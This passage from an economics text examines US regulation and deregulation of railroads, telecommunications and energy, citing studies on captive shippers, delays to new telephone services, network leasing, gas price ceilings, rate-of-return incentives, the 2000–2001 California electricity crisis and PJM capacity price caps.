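where C is the cost of carrying one more ton and e measures how strongly customers react to price. If e is 2, a rate increase of 1 percent loses 2 percent of the traffic. With C at $10 and e at 2, the monopoly price is $20. If the ICC had been holding the rate at $15, a static model would predict an increase of a third. But if C falls by 44 percent to $5.60, as Wilson's upper figure for average costs would suggest, the monopoly price is $11.20. The customer pays 25 percent less than under regulation, even though the railroad is using all its market power.

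Economists also underestimated competition between railroads. Winston cites Darius Gaskins, an economist who taught that two sellers could keep prices high, then ran the Burlington Northern railroad and found that competition between two railroads was often fierce. Gaskins had an interest in saying so, but there were other pressures on rates. A company planning a factory can sign a long-term rail contract before it chooses a site, while railroads serving different sites can still compete for its business. A power station in Alabama can respond to a high rate on coal from Colorado by buying coal from Kentucky, if a different railroad can deliver it.

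### Shippers with one railroad

Some customers, known as captive shippers, have access to only one railroad and no satisfactory alternative. They typically send coal, grain or chemicals in quantities too large for trucks. Falling average rates don't necessarily help them, because the freedom to set prices also gave railroads more room to charge high rates where competition is weak.

Moore thinks the government should not protect captive shippers at all. Coal and grain sell in competitive markets, so a railroad that charges too much will price its customer out of business and lose the traffic. If a mine has unusually low costs, a high freight rate only moves some of its extra profit from the mine's shareholders to the railroad's.

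This argument works well for a rich coal seam, which is there whatever the railroad charges, but it is weaker for a chemical plant. Once the owner has built the plant, the railroad can raise the rate until the plant barely covers its running costs, and investors who expect this will hesitate to build another. A long-term contract signed before construction helps, but plants often outlast their contracts.

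Mergers have made the problem worse in some places. Winston distinguishes end-to-end mergers, which join lines that meet and have made railroads more efficient, from mergers of parallel lines, which may have reduced competition while saving little. Merger conditions are supposed to protect customers, but they can take decades to settle. When the Union Pacific took over the Southern Pacific in 1996, regulators gave a rival, now called BNSF, rights to use some of the merged company's track. In 2016 the Surface Transportation Board, which replaced the ICC, granted BNSF access to terminal track around Lake Charles, Louisiana, under those conditions. In July 2026 it settled what BNSF must pay, according to the Board's *STB Finalizes BNSF Access Terms to Ensure Competition in Lake Charles* (2026).

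Service has also broken down more than once. In 1997 trains jammed for months around Houston after the Southern Pacific merger. In 2022 crew shortages at the four largest US railroads disrupted deliveries across the country.

### The dispute over forced switching

Reciprocal switching is one remedy for captive shippers. The railroad that serves a factory moves the factory's cars a short distance to a second railroad, for a fee, and the second railroad carries them the rest of the way. The Staggers Act let the regulator order this when it is practicable and in the public interest, or when it is necessary for competitive service.

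In 1985 the ICC adopted rules on reciprocal switching that, as later interpreted, required a shipper to prove anticompetitive conduct by the railroad. A shippers' association counted only four requests under those rules, all denied, according to Agri-Pulse's *Rail regulator exceeded authority with reciprocal switching rule, appeals court rules*. The regulator has never ordered switching under the 1985 rules.

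After the 2022 crew shortages, the board tried a different approach with a 2024 rule that let a customer with access to one large railroad ask for switching when service fell below specified levels (*STB Adopts Final Rule For Reciprocal Switching*, 2024). The railroads sued, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw the rule out, holding that the board had exceeded its authority (Stephens, *Federal court vacates STB's reciprocal switching rule*, 2025).

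The Surface Transportation Board then proposed, in January 2026, to repeal the 1985 rules so that it could judge each request under the statute's broader wording. It presented the plan as deregulation in *STB Proposes to Eliminate Barriers to Competition by Repealing Regulations* (2026). But the 1985 rules mainly restrict the regulator, so repealing them would shorten the rulebook while making it easier for the government to force a railroad to share its customers. The coal, chemical, cement and petroleum industries support the repeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Oil and Chemical Sectors Back Repeal of Railroad Access Limits* (2026). The board's news releases from late July to 4 December 2026 do not include a final decision.

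### Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern

The board is also considering the largest railroad merger ever proposed in the United States. Union Pacific, which operates in the west, wants to buy Norfolk Southern, which operates in the east, in an $85 billion deal that would create the first railroad to span the country. Workers, shippers and rival railroads oppose the merger (Baratta, 2026, *Regulators Finally Poised to Review America’s Biggest Rail Merger*). The companies say they would win freight from trucks and other railroads.

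The case falls under stricter merger rules that the board adopted in 2001. The main change, according to Progressive Railroading's *STB's new merger rules no surprise* (2001), is that applicants must show that a merger would enhance competition where needed to offset its harm, and must plan for service problems.

The board rejected the first application in January 2026 as incomplete. The application lacked both the full merger agreement and market-share projections that matched the companies' claims about winning new traffic, according to ATDA's *STB Rejects UP–NS Merger Application Without Prejudice* (2026), a notice from the train dispatchers' union. The companies reapplied in April, and the board accepted the new application in May but paused the case until they supplied more information (*STB Accepts UP-NS Merger Application for Consideration*, 2026). It wanted to know, among other things,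 how the merger would enhance competition, what would happen to shippers whose choice of railroads would fall from two to one or from three to two, and whether other railroads would respond by merging.

The case resumed in August, and in September the board refused requests to reject the application without a full review. By 20 November, more than 130 new filings had arrived in the first round of comments, according to *Ya Gotta Read All The Comments* (Mathews, 2026). On 4 December the board's environmental office announced it would prepare an environmental impact statement.

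The two networks mostly meet end to end rather than overlap, and mergers of that kind have the better record. But this one could remove a form of competition that has held rates down since 1980. The Alabama power station can bargain by threatening to switch between Colorado and Kentucky coal only if different railroads carry them, and a single company with lines in both regions could set both rates. Final briefs are due on 28 May 2027, and the board must decide within 90 days of closing the record, according to Rocker, Union Pacific's head of marketing and sales.

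## Telecommunications: approval of new services and shared networks

Telephone companies, like railroads, have high fixed costs, so for most of the twentieth century governments treated the telephone as a natural monopoly. In the United States that monopoly belonged mainly to AT&T, which owned most of the local lines, nearly all the long-distance lines and the factories that made the telephones. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and state commissions regulated its prices and required it to get permission before offering a new service. From 1996 the large local companies also had an access obligation, which required them to lease parts of their networks to rivals at regulated prices.

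### Permission to sell a new service

A telephone company had to apply to regulators before offering a new service, whereas a cereal maker can take a new brand straight to supermarkets. Competitors could use the regulatory proceedings to delay the service. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimated what two such delays cost consumers.

The first concerned voicemail. In 1981 AT&T asked the FCC for permission to provide it through the exchanges that handled ordinary calls. The FCC feared that AT&T would subsidise voicemail with income from its local monopoly, and insisted on a separate operation. AT&T said the necessary redesign would take three years. A few months later, the court judgment that broke up AT&T barred its local companies from selling "information services", including voicemail. The FCC had expected other firms to offer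 voicemail to households and small businesses, but none did. The court relaxed the ban in 1988, and the local companies introduced voicemail in 1990. Hausman thinks they would otherwise have done so five to seven years earlier. By 1996 they had 16 million voicemail subscribers.

Cellular telephones took longer. The technology was ready in the early 1970s, but American service began only in late 1983, in Chicago, because the FCC could not decide who should provide it. AT&T, which had invented the system, wanted a single operator in each city, while its potential rivals wanted the FCC to keep AT&T out. In the early 1980s the FCC settled on two operators per city and reserved one licence for the local telephone company. It planned to award the other by comparing applicants at hearings, but these were likely to be delayed by litigation, and it later used lotteries in smaller markets. Scandinavia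 and Japan already had cellular service by then. Around the time of the breakup, AT&T forecast about one million American subscribers by 1999. By the end of 1996 there were 42 million.

### Turning a delay into a figure

Someone who would pay $12 a month for a service that costs $8 gains $4 a month by buying it, which economists call consumer surplus. A service that is not on sale provides no surplus, the same as one priced too high for anyone to buy. Hausman therefore followed a method the economist John Hicks proposed in 1940 and estimated the virtual price, at which demand would fall to zero. The lost benefit is the surplus consumers would have gained if the price had fallen from the virtual price to the actual one.

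Hausman estimated how demand for voicemail responds to price by comparing subscriptions in 18 states from 1991 to 1994, when monthly prices ranged from $2.80 to $11. High demand can raise prices, so he used prices in other states to isolate price differences that came from costs. He found that a 1 percent higher price reduced subscriptions by about 1.6 percent.

His figures are enough to work out the cost of one year's delay. Suppose 16 million people pay $8 a month, and demand falls along a straight line as the price rises. If each 1 percent increase loses 1.6 percent of the customers, an increase of about 62 percent, or $5, loses all of them. The virtual price is therefore $13. The keenest customer gains $5 a month, the least keen gains almost nothing, and the average gain is $2.50. A year without the service costs consumers

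½ × ($13 − $8) × 16 million × 12 = $480 million

Suppose that regulators allow the service but their rules raise its price by 10 percent. On the same straight-line demand curve, customers lose about $140 million a year, nearly $130 million of it in higher bills for those who keep the service. A delay costs customers the whole $480 million and leaves the company with no revenue from the service. This is why Hausman thinks delays do far more damage than badly set prices.

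He treated $480 million as a lower bound, because a straight demand line probably understates what the keenest customers would pay. With a curved line, his preferred estimate was $1.27 billion a year. For cellular service, the lower bound was $24 billion and his preferred estimate was $50 billion. Because equipment cost more in earlier years, he also estimated the loss for 1983 alone, as if Americans had already had cellular service for a decade. At prices 50 percent above those of 1994, the loss was $33.5 billion, or $16.7 billion if demand was also half as large.

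The higher estimates depend on how much people would have bought at prices that no company ever charged. For cellular service, customers responded so little to price that the curved demand line implied an infinite benefit, so Hausman had to limit the calculation to the change since 1985. The resulting estimate of $50 billion has a standard error of $23 billion. Ariel Pakes, an economist who commented on Hausman's paper, distrusted the demand model, partly because it left out answering machines, the main alternative to voicemail. He still found the lower bounds convincing, since the person who valued voicemail most would surely have paid another $5.

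Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, raised a more serious problem. A cellular handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so a 50 percent allowance for higher prices was probably far too small. The problem grows the further back the estimate goes, so Hausman's total of nearly $100 billion for cellular service is less reliable than his estimate that the last years of delay cost billions. Rosston pointed out one benefit of the delay. The FCC's decisions of 1974 and 1975 would have given each city a single operator, but by the early 1980s it had decided on two. He also suggested that the FCC might have withheld permission for voicemail in order to press the telephone companies to open their networks. Hausman replied that this used consumers as pawns.

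*Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* supports the general point with evidence from Indiana. It compared services introduced under rate-of-return regulation, a form of cost-of-service regulation, with those introduced under a looser alternative. Under the looser rules, the company created new services at three times the rate, and expected approval delays nearly disappeared. However, the study counts services, some of which may have been worth little to customers.

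The FCC delayed voicemail and cellular service mainly because it was worried about competition. Hausman complained that it never weighed this worry against what customers were losing. These delays differ from drug trials and the proposed approval of AI models before release, because neither service posed a danger that a regulator needed time to examine.

### Connecting to AT&T's network

AT&T used to forbid customers to attach equipment it had not supplied. In 1956 a federal court sided with the maker of the Hush-a-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece for privacy. In 1968 the FCC ruled that customers could use the Carterfone, which connected mobile radios to the telephone network. AT&T warned that outside equipment could damage the network, and required customers to rent a protective connector. The FCC replaced this requirement in the 1970s with technical standards that any manufacturer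 could meet. Alfred Kahn, an economist who had led the Civil Aeronautics Board as it loosened airline regulation, wrote in *Deregulation* that telephone equipment was fully deregulated and highly competitive by 1990.

Competition in long-distance calls developed in a similar way. Regulators kept long-distance prices high to hold down local ones, which gave large customers a reason to look for alternatives. In 1959 the FCC let them build their own microwave radio links, and in 1969 it allowed a small company called MCI to sell capacity on such links. But MCI's customers still needed AT&T's local lines at both ends of a call, so AT&T could obstruct a competitor by refusing or degrading the connection.

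The Justice Department sued AT&T under the antitrust laws in 1974, and they settled in 1982. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional companies, and kept long-distance service and equipment manufacturing. The settlement was meant to separate the local monopoly from the businesses where competition was possible. It barred the regional companies from long-distance service so that they would have no long-distance business of their own to favour.

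According to Kahn, nobody planned this sequence. Each step opened the network further and led to the next. He observed that most telephone transactions, including much of AT&T's business, were still thoroughly regulated in 1990.

### Leasing parts of the network

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended the local monopolies that states had granted. It required the established local companies to lease "unbundled network elements", such as the wire to a customer's house or the use of an exchange, so that a new competitor could sell telephone service without building a whole network. In return, a regional company could sell long-distance service in its own territory once it had met a 14-point checklist showing that its local market was open. The Economic Report of the President (1996) argued that consumers needed safeguards against existing monopolies until competition developed.

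Under the Act, lease prices were to reflect cost and could include a reasonable profit. Brookings' *Are We Deregulating Telephone Services* noted that this extended cost-based regulation when most regulators were moving away from it. The FCC chose a method called total element long-run incremental cost. It bases the price of each element on what the element would cost to build and run today with efficient current technology, plus a share of common costs, regardless of what the company originally paid. This was meant to imitate a competitive market, where sellers cannot charge more because they once bought expensive equipment.

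Falling equipment prices make this harder than it sounds. Hausman gives the example of an exchange switch that cost about $200 per line in the late 1980s and $70 or less by 1997. A company that expects such a fall has to recover more of its money in the early years, while the equipment is still valuable. If I is the price of the equipment, r the required return and d the rate at which equipment prices and the charges for using them fall each year, the annual charge in the first year has to be

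P = (r + d) × I

If the price is $200, the return is 10 percent and the price falls 8 percent a year, the charge is $36. Without the allowance for falling prices, it is $20. Hausman accused the FCC of leaving this allowance out. Rosston replied that the FCC's order told state regulators, who set the actual prices, to include it through their depreciation schedules.

Hausman's second objection concerns sunk costs, such as the cost of laying cable, which a company cannot recover if a project fails. A competitor that leases by the month can wait to see whether a new service succeeds, and can leave if it does not. Hausman and Sidak (2014), in *Telecommunications Regulation*, call this a "free option", because the competitor can benefit from success without paying for the risk of failure.

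Suppose a new fibre network costs $100 million and has an even chance of being worth $160 million or $60 million. On average it is worth $110 million, so a company would build it. If competitors can lease it at cost, they will lease it when it succeeds, and the owner will get back only $100 million. When it fails, they won't lease it, and the owner will be left with $60 million. The average falls to $80 million, so the company will not build. To break even, the owner would need $140 million from leases when the network succeeds, which is 40 percent above cost. Hausman calculated that lease prices should include a much larger markup on the sunk part of an investment, more than three times its cost.

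Rosston answered that regulators could allow for the risk by setting a higher return. According to Hausman and Sidak, state regulators almost always used the company's ordinary cost of capital instead. Pakes also expected the rules to discourage innovation, but was not persuaded by Hausman's formula and noted that the local companies would keep their monopoly if there were no other routes to customers. Hausman had testified for those companies before the FCC. The objection is strongest for networks not yet built and weaker for copper lines laid decades earlier, when cost-of-service regulation had allowed companies to recover their costs.

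### Whether leasing led to building

The FCC expected new companies to lease at first, win customers, and then build their own networks. US evidence does not support this. Leased elements provided 24 percent of the new companies' lines at the end of 1999 and 58 percent by June 2003. This rise could mean only that more newcomers were starting out, so Hausman and Sidak also followed 17 companies from 2000 to 2004. Only about a quarter increased the share of lines on their own facilities in 2000, before the telecommunications crash, and most relied on leasing as much as before.

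The effect on the established companies' investment is less clear. A study by Robert Willig and others, commissioned by AT&T, by then the largest company leasing local lines, found that a 1 percent cut in lease prices raised this investment by 2.1 to 2.9 percent, presumably because competition forced the established companies to improve. The economist Robert Crandall found instead that investment fell most in states that had cut lease prices. The boom and crash in telecommunications around 2000 distorted both sets of figures.

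European countries introduced leasing rules at different times, which allows a better comparison. *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012) studied more than 70 telephone companies in 20 European Union countries from 1997 to 2006. It scored each country by which of five access rules it had adopted, such as a duty to lease the line to a customer's house, and measured investment by changes in the value of each company's physical assets. Regulators may respond to investment as well as influence it, so the study used regulation in neighbouring countries and the political positions of governments to isolate the effect of the rules.

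In the older member states, the score rose by about half of its full range between 1997 and 2002. Grajek and Röller estimated that such an increase left established companies with 47 percent less infrastructure in the long run, while the newcomers' combined infrastructure nearly doubled. But the newcomers had started from a small base, and each invested less on average, which suggests they were leasing instead of building. The net loss across the European Union was about €16.4 billion, or 23 percent of all infrastructure.

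These estimates are uncertain. Without the correction for regulators' responses, the study found no significant effect of access rules on investment, and some of the corrected results are only weakly significant. Deutsche Telekom, Germany's established telephone company, funded the work. Grajek and Röller also stress that they did not measure prices or consumer welfare, and some of the missing investment might have wastefully duplicated existing lines.

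### Competition from other networks

American courts repeatedly struck down the FCC's leasing rules, and in February 2005 the commission decided to phase out the most generous one, which had let competitors lease a complete local service at regulated prices. AT&T and MCI, whose plans for the local market depended on that rule, announced that they would leave the market, and two of the regional companies created by the 1984 breakup soon agreed to buy them. Most other competitors that had relied on the rule collapsed.

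New competition came from companies with their own networks. Cable television companies had 180,000 telephone customers in early 2000 and 2.5 million by September 2003, and by the end of 2006 all the large ones offered calls, increasingly over the internet. Many households also gave up their home line for a mobile phone. In 2006 California's regulator attributed to mobile phones about half of the main household lines that established companies had lost. The FCC had dismissed cable as an alternative in 1999, saying it mostly reached homes and generally carried signals in only one direction.

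In 2003 the FCC exempted new fibre networks from the leasing rules, and two of the largest established companies soon began laying fibre to homes. The timing fits Hausman's argument, although competition from cable gave them another reason to invest.

The long-distance part of the 1996 bargain produced clearer gains for customers. Hausman, Sidak and Gregory Leonard compared states where a regional company had won permission to sell long-distance service with states where it had not. The average customer's long-distance bill was 8 to 11 percent lower where the company had entered, and new competitors also gained a larger share of local service in those states. Delaying the regional companies' entry therefore hurt customers, because a ban meant to protect competition was by then keeping out a strong competitor.

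### Two readings of the 1996 Act

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, draws a different lesson in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026). Wheeler credits the growth of the early internet to open standards and open networks, which let small challengers such as Google and Facebook reach users without permission from established companies. In Wheeler's view the 1996 Act was right to focus on chokepoints, but it did not cover the internet services that were emerging over the telephone network. The companies behind those services grew, closed their systems to challengers and used their position to favour their own products. Mergers also put much of the old AT&T back together. Wheeler concludes that competition needs constant protection, and proposes similar access duties for AI companies.

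The history of telephone equipment supports part of this argument. People could connect a modem to a telephone line without asking the telephone company, and internet providers could reach customers over ordinary calls. These rights cost the network owner little and did not limit what it could earn on a new investment. The evidence is much weaker for the duty to lease lines at cost, which did limit those earnings. That duty did not lead most competitors to build networks, and the European estimates suggest that it reduced investment. Cable companies, which had no comparable duty, served nearly two-thirds of the American households that had broadband in 2003.

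Wheeler's claim about the next layer is harder to judge, because the essay gives a history of the internet companies but no comparison. Testing it would require measuring new services, investment and prices in similar markets, some where dominant platforms had to admit competitors and others where they did not. The evidence on leasing has a similar gap. Hausman and Sidak show that American local telephone prices rose faster after 1996 than before, but other changes to telephone charges account for part of the increase. Comparing what customers paid over the following decades in Europe, where leasing continued, and in the United States, where much of it ended, would show whether the lost investment affected customers.

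## Energy: price ceilings, cost-based rates and partial deregulation

Gas and electricity reach customers through pipes and wires that, like local telephone lines, are expensive to duplicate. But many companies can own gas wells and power stations and compete with one another. For decades, US regulators controlled prices at every stage. Congress later stopped regulating the price of gas at the well, and some states stopped regulating the price of power from generating plants, but the pipes and wires stayed regulated.

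### The ceiling on gas prices at the well

In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled that federal control of gas prices extended to what producers charged interstate pipelines. Thousands of companies produced gas, so there was no monopoly to restrain. Regulation had kept rates above cost in trucking, another competitive industry, but according to Kwoka's *Twenty-Five Years of Deregulation* (2002), it generally held gas prices below the cost of producing more.

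Under federal price ceilings, customers wanted more gas than producers would supply. The ceilings did not cover gas sold within the state that produced it, so producers in Texas and Louisiana sold more in their own states, and interstate pipelines ran short. By the 1970s pipelines were cutting deliveries to factories, and local gas companies in many places refused to connect new houses.

A shortage does harm even if the total amount of gas is fixed, because the gas may go to people who value it less. Suppose there is enough for only one of two houses. The owner of the older house, which already has a connection, would pay up to $200 a year above the ceiling price, and the owner of the new house would pay up to $800 above it. Without the ceiling, the price would rise more than $200 above that level and the new house would get the gas. Under the ceiling, the older house keeps it, the owners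 cannot trade, and $600 a year of benefit is lost. Economists call this loss the allocative cost.

Lucas Davis and Lutz Kilian estimated that the allocative cost in American homes averaged $3.6 billion a year from 1950 to 2000, in 2000 dollars. Nobody can observe how much gas an unconnected household would have used, but *Pricing Energy Efficiently* (Davis 2014) explains that by the 1990s buyers of new homes could choose gas freely. Davis and Kilian used those buyers' choices to model household demand, then calculated how much gas households would have used in earlier decades if everyone had had access to it.

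The result depends on the assumption that households in 1965 wanted gas about as much as similar households did in the 1990s. It is also sensitive to the details of the model, since an early draft of *The Allocative Cost of Price Ceilings* put the loss at $8.1 billion a year. The lower figure, however, covers only homes and leaves out the loss from producing too little gas.

The average covers years through 2000, after the ceilings had ended, because the damage lasted. A family that could not get gas in 1972 bought an oil furnace or electric heating and often kept it for many years. Davis wrote in 2014 that household energy use still reflected the ceilings.

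Congress began to dismantle the system with the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978, which was meant to encourage new drilling while holding down customers' bills. The Act set up more than 20 categories of gas, each with its own starting price and rule for increases, according to Niskanen's *Natural Gas Price Controls*, an article based on a report for gas producers. It ended price ceilings on a small amount of costly new gas in 1979 and on most other new gas in 1985. The average price at the well then fell by more than a third between 1984 and 1989, partly because oil prices collapsed in 1986. In 1989 Congress voted to remove the remaining ceilings.

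Local gas pipes are still a regulated monopoly, and regulators also price them in a way that wastes money. Once the pipes are in the ground, supplying a little more gas costs little beyond the gas itself. Economists therefore recommend charging that cost for each unit and recovering the cost of the pipes through a fixed monthly fee. Regulators instead recover most of the pipe cost through the price of each unit. Davis and Erich Muehlegger found that homes and small businesses paid a price per unit over 40 percent above the cost of supplying one more, and estimated the resulting loss at $2.7 billion a year.

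Regulators defend these rates as a way to help poorer households, which they believe use less gas. Severin Borenstein and Davis found the link between income and gas use surprisingly weak, partly because poorer families tend to have older furnaces and less insulation. The rates destroyed more than a dollar of benefit for each dollar they transferred to the poorest 40 percent of households.

### Cost-of-service rates for electricity

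Electric utilities traditionally owned the power stations, the high-voltage lines and the local wires, and state commissions set rates for the whole service to cover its costs plus an allowed return on capital. Commissions value capital at its original purchase price less depreciation.

The allowed return is a weighted average of what lenders and shareholders require. In an example from Joskow's *Regulation of Natural Monopoly* (2007), half of a utility's capital is debt at 8 percent, a tenth is preferred shares at 6 percent, and the rest is ordinary shares. If the commission decides that ordinary shareholders need 12 percent, the allowed return is 9.4 percent. Hearings concentrate on the return that shareholders need because it has to be estimated, while the interest on the debt is on record.

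Counting capital at its original price lets investors recover what they put in, but customers pay most for a plant when it is new and almost nothing for it when it is old, even if it runs just as well. Rates can jump when the utility replaces the plant.

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, identified a perverse incentive in this kind of regulation. Suppose the regulator lets a company recover its running costs and earn a return s on its capital K, while investors would accept a lower return r. The most profit the company can make, beyond what investors require, is

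profit = (s − r) × K

The company can raise that limit only by owning more capital. It therefore treats capital as cheaper than it is, and uses more of it than it needs to produce the same output at the lowest cost.

For example, a utility could meet demand with $100 million of equipment and $30 million a year in running costs, or with $200 million of equipment and $25 million a year. If investors require an 8 percent return, the first plan costs $38 million a year and the second costs $41 million. But if the regulator allows a 10 percent return, the company earns $2 million a year more than investors require under the first plan and $4 million more under the second. Customers pay $40 million a year under the first plan and $45 million under the second. Of the additional $5 million, shareholders get $2 million and $3 million is wasted. An agency that set AI companies' prices this way, with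 a generous return on data centres, would give them the same reason to overbuild.

Averch and Johnson applied the model to telephone and telegraph companies. They noticed that a company could also gain by entering another regulated market at a loss, because its capital there would raise the total profit it was allowed. It could then drive out competitors whose costs were lower.

In the Averch-Johnson model, lowering the allowed return toward the cost of capital makes the waste worse. Suppose customers will pay up to $50 million a year and running costs stay near $25 million. The remaining $25 million is a 10 percent return on $250 million of capital, or an 8.5 percent return on $294 million. The lower return therefore lets the company own more capital before it reaches the limit. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of lecture notes, lists the belief that a lower return reduces the waste among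 common misunderstandings of the model.

Joskow (1974), in *Inflation and Environmental Concern*, objected that regulators do not work as the model assumes. As Rose explains, a commission uses the allowed return to calculate a price and then fixes it. The price stays in force until the next review, whatever return the company earns. Suppose the utility in the example chose the cheaper plan and collects $40 million a year. If it cuts its running costs by $2 million, it keeps the savings until the next review. If it buys equipment it doesn't need, it pays for that itself until then. When reviews are far apart, cost-of-service regulation works much like a price cap.

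Early tests of the Averch-Johnson effect were not very successful, according to Joskow's 2007 survey. The waste researchers did find in regulated companies came mostly from poor cost control, which the model leaves out.

Newer evidence suggests that the allowed return does affect investment. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) used a large database of utility rate cases and found that commissions allowed shareholders significantly more than several measures of the cost of capital. Because utilities chose when to ask for a review, allowed returns rose quickly when capital became more expensive and fell slowly when it became cheaper. A one-percentage-point increase in the return on equity led utilities to own 2 to 4 percent more capital.

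This result fits the idea that a higher return makes investment more attractive, but not the strict Averch-Johnson model, in which a lower return leads to more capital. One likely reason is that a real utility needs the commission's approval to recover the cost of a large project, so it cannot keep adding capital until customers refuse to pay.

The American Economic Liberties Project's *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025) proposes to eliminate the premium utilities earn over their cost of capital. That would lower bills and remove the reward for building unnecessary projects, but also the reward for building useful ones. If a commission set the return slightly too low, the utility would have a reason not to build at all.

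### Opening generation to competition

Starting in the late 1990s, some states separated power stations from the wires. Utilities sold many of their plants or moved them into companies that charged market prices, and an independent operator ran the transmission network and the wholesale market. *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 2024) reports that regulators still set rates for transmission and local distribution based on cost of service. Many other states kept the old system.

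In a typical wholesale market, generators submit offers for each hour. The operator accepts the cheapest offers until supply meets demand. It pays every accepted generator the price of the most expensive accepted offer, so a company that cuts its costs keeps the saving.

Kwoka thought electricity was much harder to deregulate than the earlier industries. Supply must match constantly changing demand at every moment, and utilities could not store electricity. One company's use of the grid can also congest lines that others need. The possible gains were smaller too, because regulated electricity prices had not been as far from costs as air fares had been.

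The evidence on power stations shows modest gains. Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram (2007), in *Do Markets Reduce Costs?*, studied plants burning coal, oil and gas from 1981 to 1999. Investor-owned plants in states that restructured cut their labour and other non-fuel costs by 3 to 5 percent compared with investor-owned plants elsewhere. Publicly owned plants, which the reforms hardly touched, improved the least. Fuel is the largest expense of fossil-fuel plants, and fuel efficiency did not clearly improve. The data end when most markets were just opening, so they mainly show companies preparing for competition.

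Davis and Wolfram (2012) found a larger effect in nuclear power, where about half of the country's reactors passed to companies selling at market prices. Operating performance rose by about 10 percent, mainly because the reactors spent less time shut down for refuelling and repairs. The extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion a year.

Deregulation can lower costs and still raise prices. MacKay and Mercadal (2022), in *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, used detailed data on electricity transactions and found that sellers' markups rose by more than their costs fell, so consumers paid more. Most of the effect came from market power at the wholesale level. Kwoka had warned that freeing prices before new competitors arrive lets existing companies charge more, as happened with air cargo after 1975.

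Other economists doubt that restructuring raised prices much. Knowledge Problem's *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?* cites James Bushnell's observation that, outside California, price increases in restructured states were similar to those in states that kept integrated utilities. But Bushnell compared overall price trends, and markups could still have risen if costs fell. Fuel costs also complicate the comparison because a gas-fired plant often sets the price for every generator in a wholesale market. Higher gas prices can therefore raise electricity prices more than they would under cost-of-service rates.

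Texas opened most of its retail electricity market to competition in 2002 but let cities and cooperatives that owned their utilities stay out. Retail prices in the competitive areas rose until 2006, but Hartley, Medlock and Jankovska found significant price decreases in all five competitive markets after controlling for wholesale prices and regional wages, according to AIER, a free-market research institute. This is good evidence that competition among retailers helped customers, but it cannot show whether generators overcharged, because their markups are part of the wholesale price that the study controlled for.

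### California, 2000 to 2001

California passed its restructuring law in 1996 and opened the new markets in 1998. The three large utilities sold most of their gas-fired power stations to a handful of outside companies. The utilities had to buy their power through a new exchange, a day or less before they needed it, and the state largely kept them from signing long-term contracts. Regulators worried that utilities would favour particular suppliers, and an open exchange made every purchase visible.

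The law also froze retail rates. Utilities had invested heavily in plants, especially nuclear ones, that were worth less in a competitive market than on their books. The legislature expected wholesale power to cost less than the frozen rate, which would let utilities use the difference to pay off these "stranded costs".

Wholesale power became expensive in the summer of 2000. Demand had grown, few new plants had opened, a dry year had reduced hydroelectric supply, and gas prices were rising. On hot days the state needed almost every plant it had. Customers on frozen rates had no reason to use less, so the operator had to pay almost any price for the last few megawatts.

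A company that owned several plants could then profit by holding one back. Suppose it has 3,000 megawatts of capacity and spends $50 to produce each megawatt-hour. The market price is $100 if it offers all its capacity and $300 if it withholds 500 megawatts. The table gives its profit for one hour, first with no advance sales and then with 2,800 megawatt-hours already sold at $60.

| | Offers everything | Withholds 500 megawatts |
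|---|---|---|
| Sells only on the day | $150,000 | $625,000 |
| Has sold 2,800 megawatt-hours in advance | $38,000 | −$47,000 |

If the company has sold no power in advance, withholding more than quadruples its profit. If it has, it must buy 300 megawatt-hours at $300 to deliver what it promised, so it loses money. California's purchase rules left most of the power unsold until the last day, so its generators could gain from a high price.

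Rose cites research on PJM, the wholesale market that served Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, where prices were lower. Generators there also had market power, but many belonged to companies that had to supply customers at fixed retail prices, so they gained much less from high wholesale prices.

Spending on wholesale power in California rose from about $2 billion in the summer of 1999 to $9 billion in the summer of 2000. Economists who compared prices with the generators' costs attributed 59 percent of the increase to market power and 21 percent to higher production costs. The rest was the extra profit that low-cost plants earn in any competitive market when prices rise.

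The utility in San Diego had already recovered its stranded costs, so its customers' rates were no longer frozen and their bills soared. The other two, Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison, bought power at the market price, sold it at the frozen rate and lost billions of dollars. California's system operator capped the price it would pay, but the cap did not fully cover imports. Enron and other traders bought power in the state, exported it on paper and sold it back above the cap.

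In December 2000 federal regulators ended the requirement that utilities buy through the exchange. By then suppliers doubted that the utilities could pay, and some did not want to sell to them. In January 2001 the grid operator imposed rotating blackouts on parts of the state, although winter demand is far below the summer peak. The state began buying electricity itself and signed long-term contracts worth about $43 billion at very high prices. Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy in April.

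In June 2001 federal regulators extended price limits to the whole western grid, so sellers no longer had a reason to export power to avoid them. Wholesale prices fell sharply that summer, partly because of the limits. Gas had also become cheaper, customers were saving power after rate increases, and the state's contracts had reduced how much generators gained from high prices.

### Price caps and calls to regulate generation again

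The western price limits did not cause the kind of shortage the gas ceilings caused. Gas producers were competing, so a low price led them to produce less. California's generators were holding supply back to raise the price, and a cap removed the reason to do so. A cap can therefore increase supply where sellers have market power, as long as it covers the cost of the most expensive plant needed.

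PJM now serves 13 states and Washington, D.C., and it is testing how far prices can be capped when new supply is also needed. Besides electricity, PJM buys capacity, which is a commitment by power stations to be available in a future year. The capacity price went from about $29 per megawatt-day in one auction to $270 in the next, in July 2024, as plants closed and demand forecasts rose. After Pennsylvania's governor complained, PJM capped prices in the following two auctions. Both reached the cap, at $329 in July 2025 and $333 in December 2025. PJM calculated that the December price would otherwise have been about $530. Even at the capped price, it bought about 6,600 megawatts less in that auction than its reliability target.

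New plants take years to build and connect, so in the short run a higher price would mostly have gone to the owners of existing ones. In the long run, investors who expect a cap whenever prices rise have less reason to build. In January 2026 the White House and several governors urged PJM to extend the cap and to hold a separate auction offering new plants 15-year contracts. Such contracts would pay for new supply without raising the price paid to existing plants, and would reduce the gain from withholding supply.

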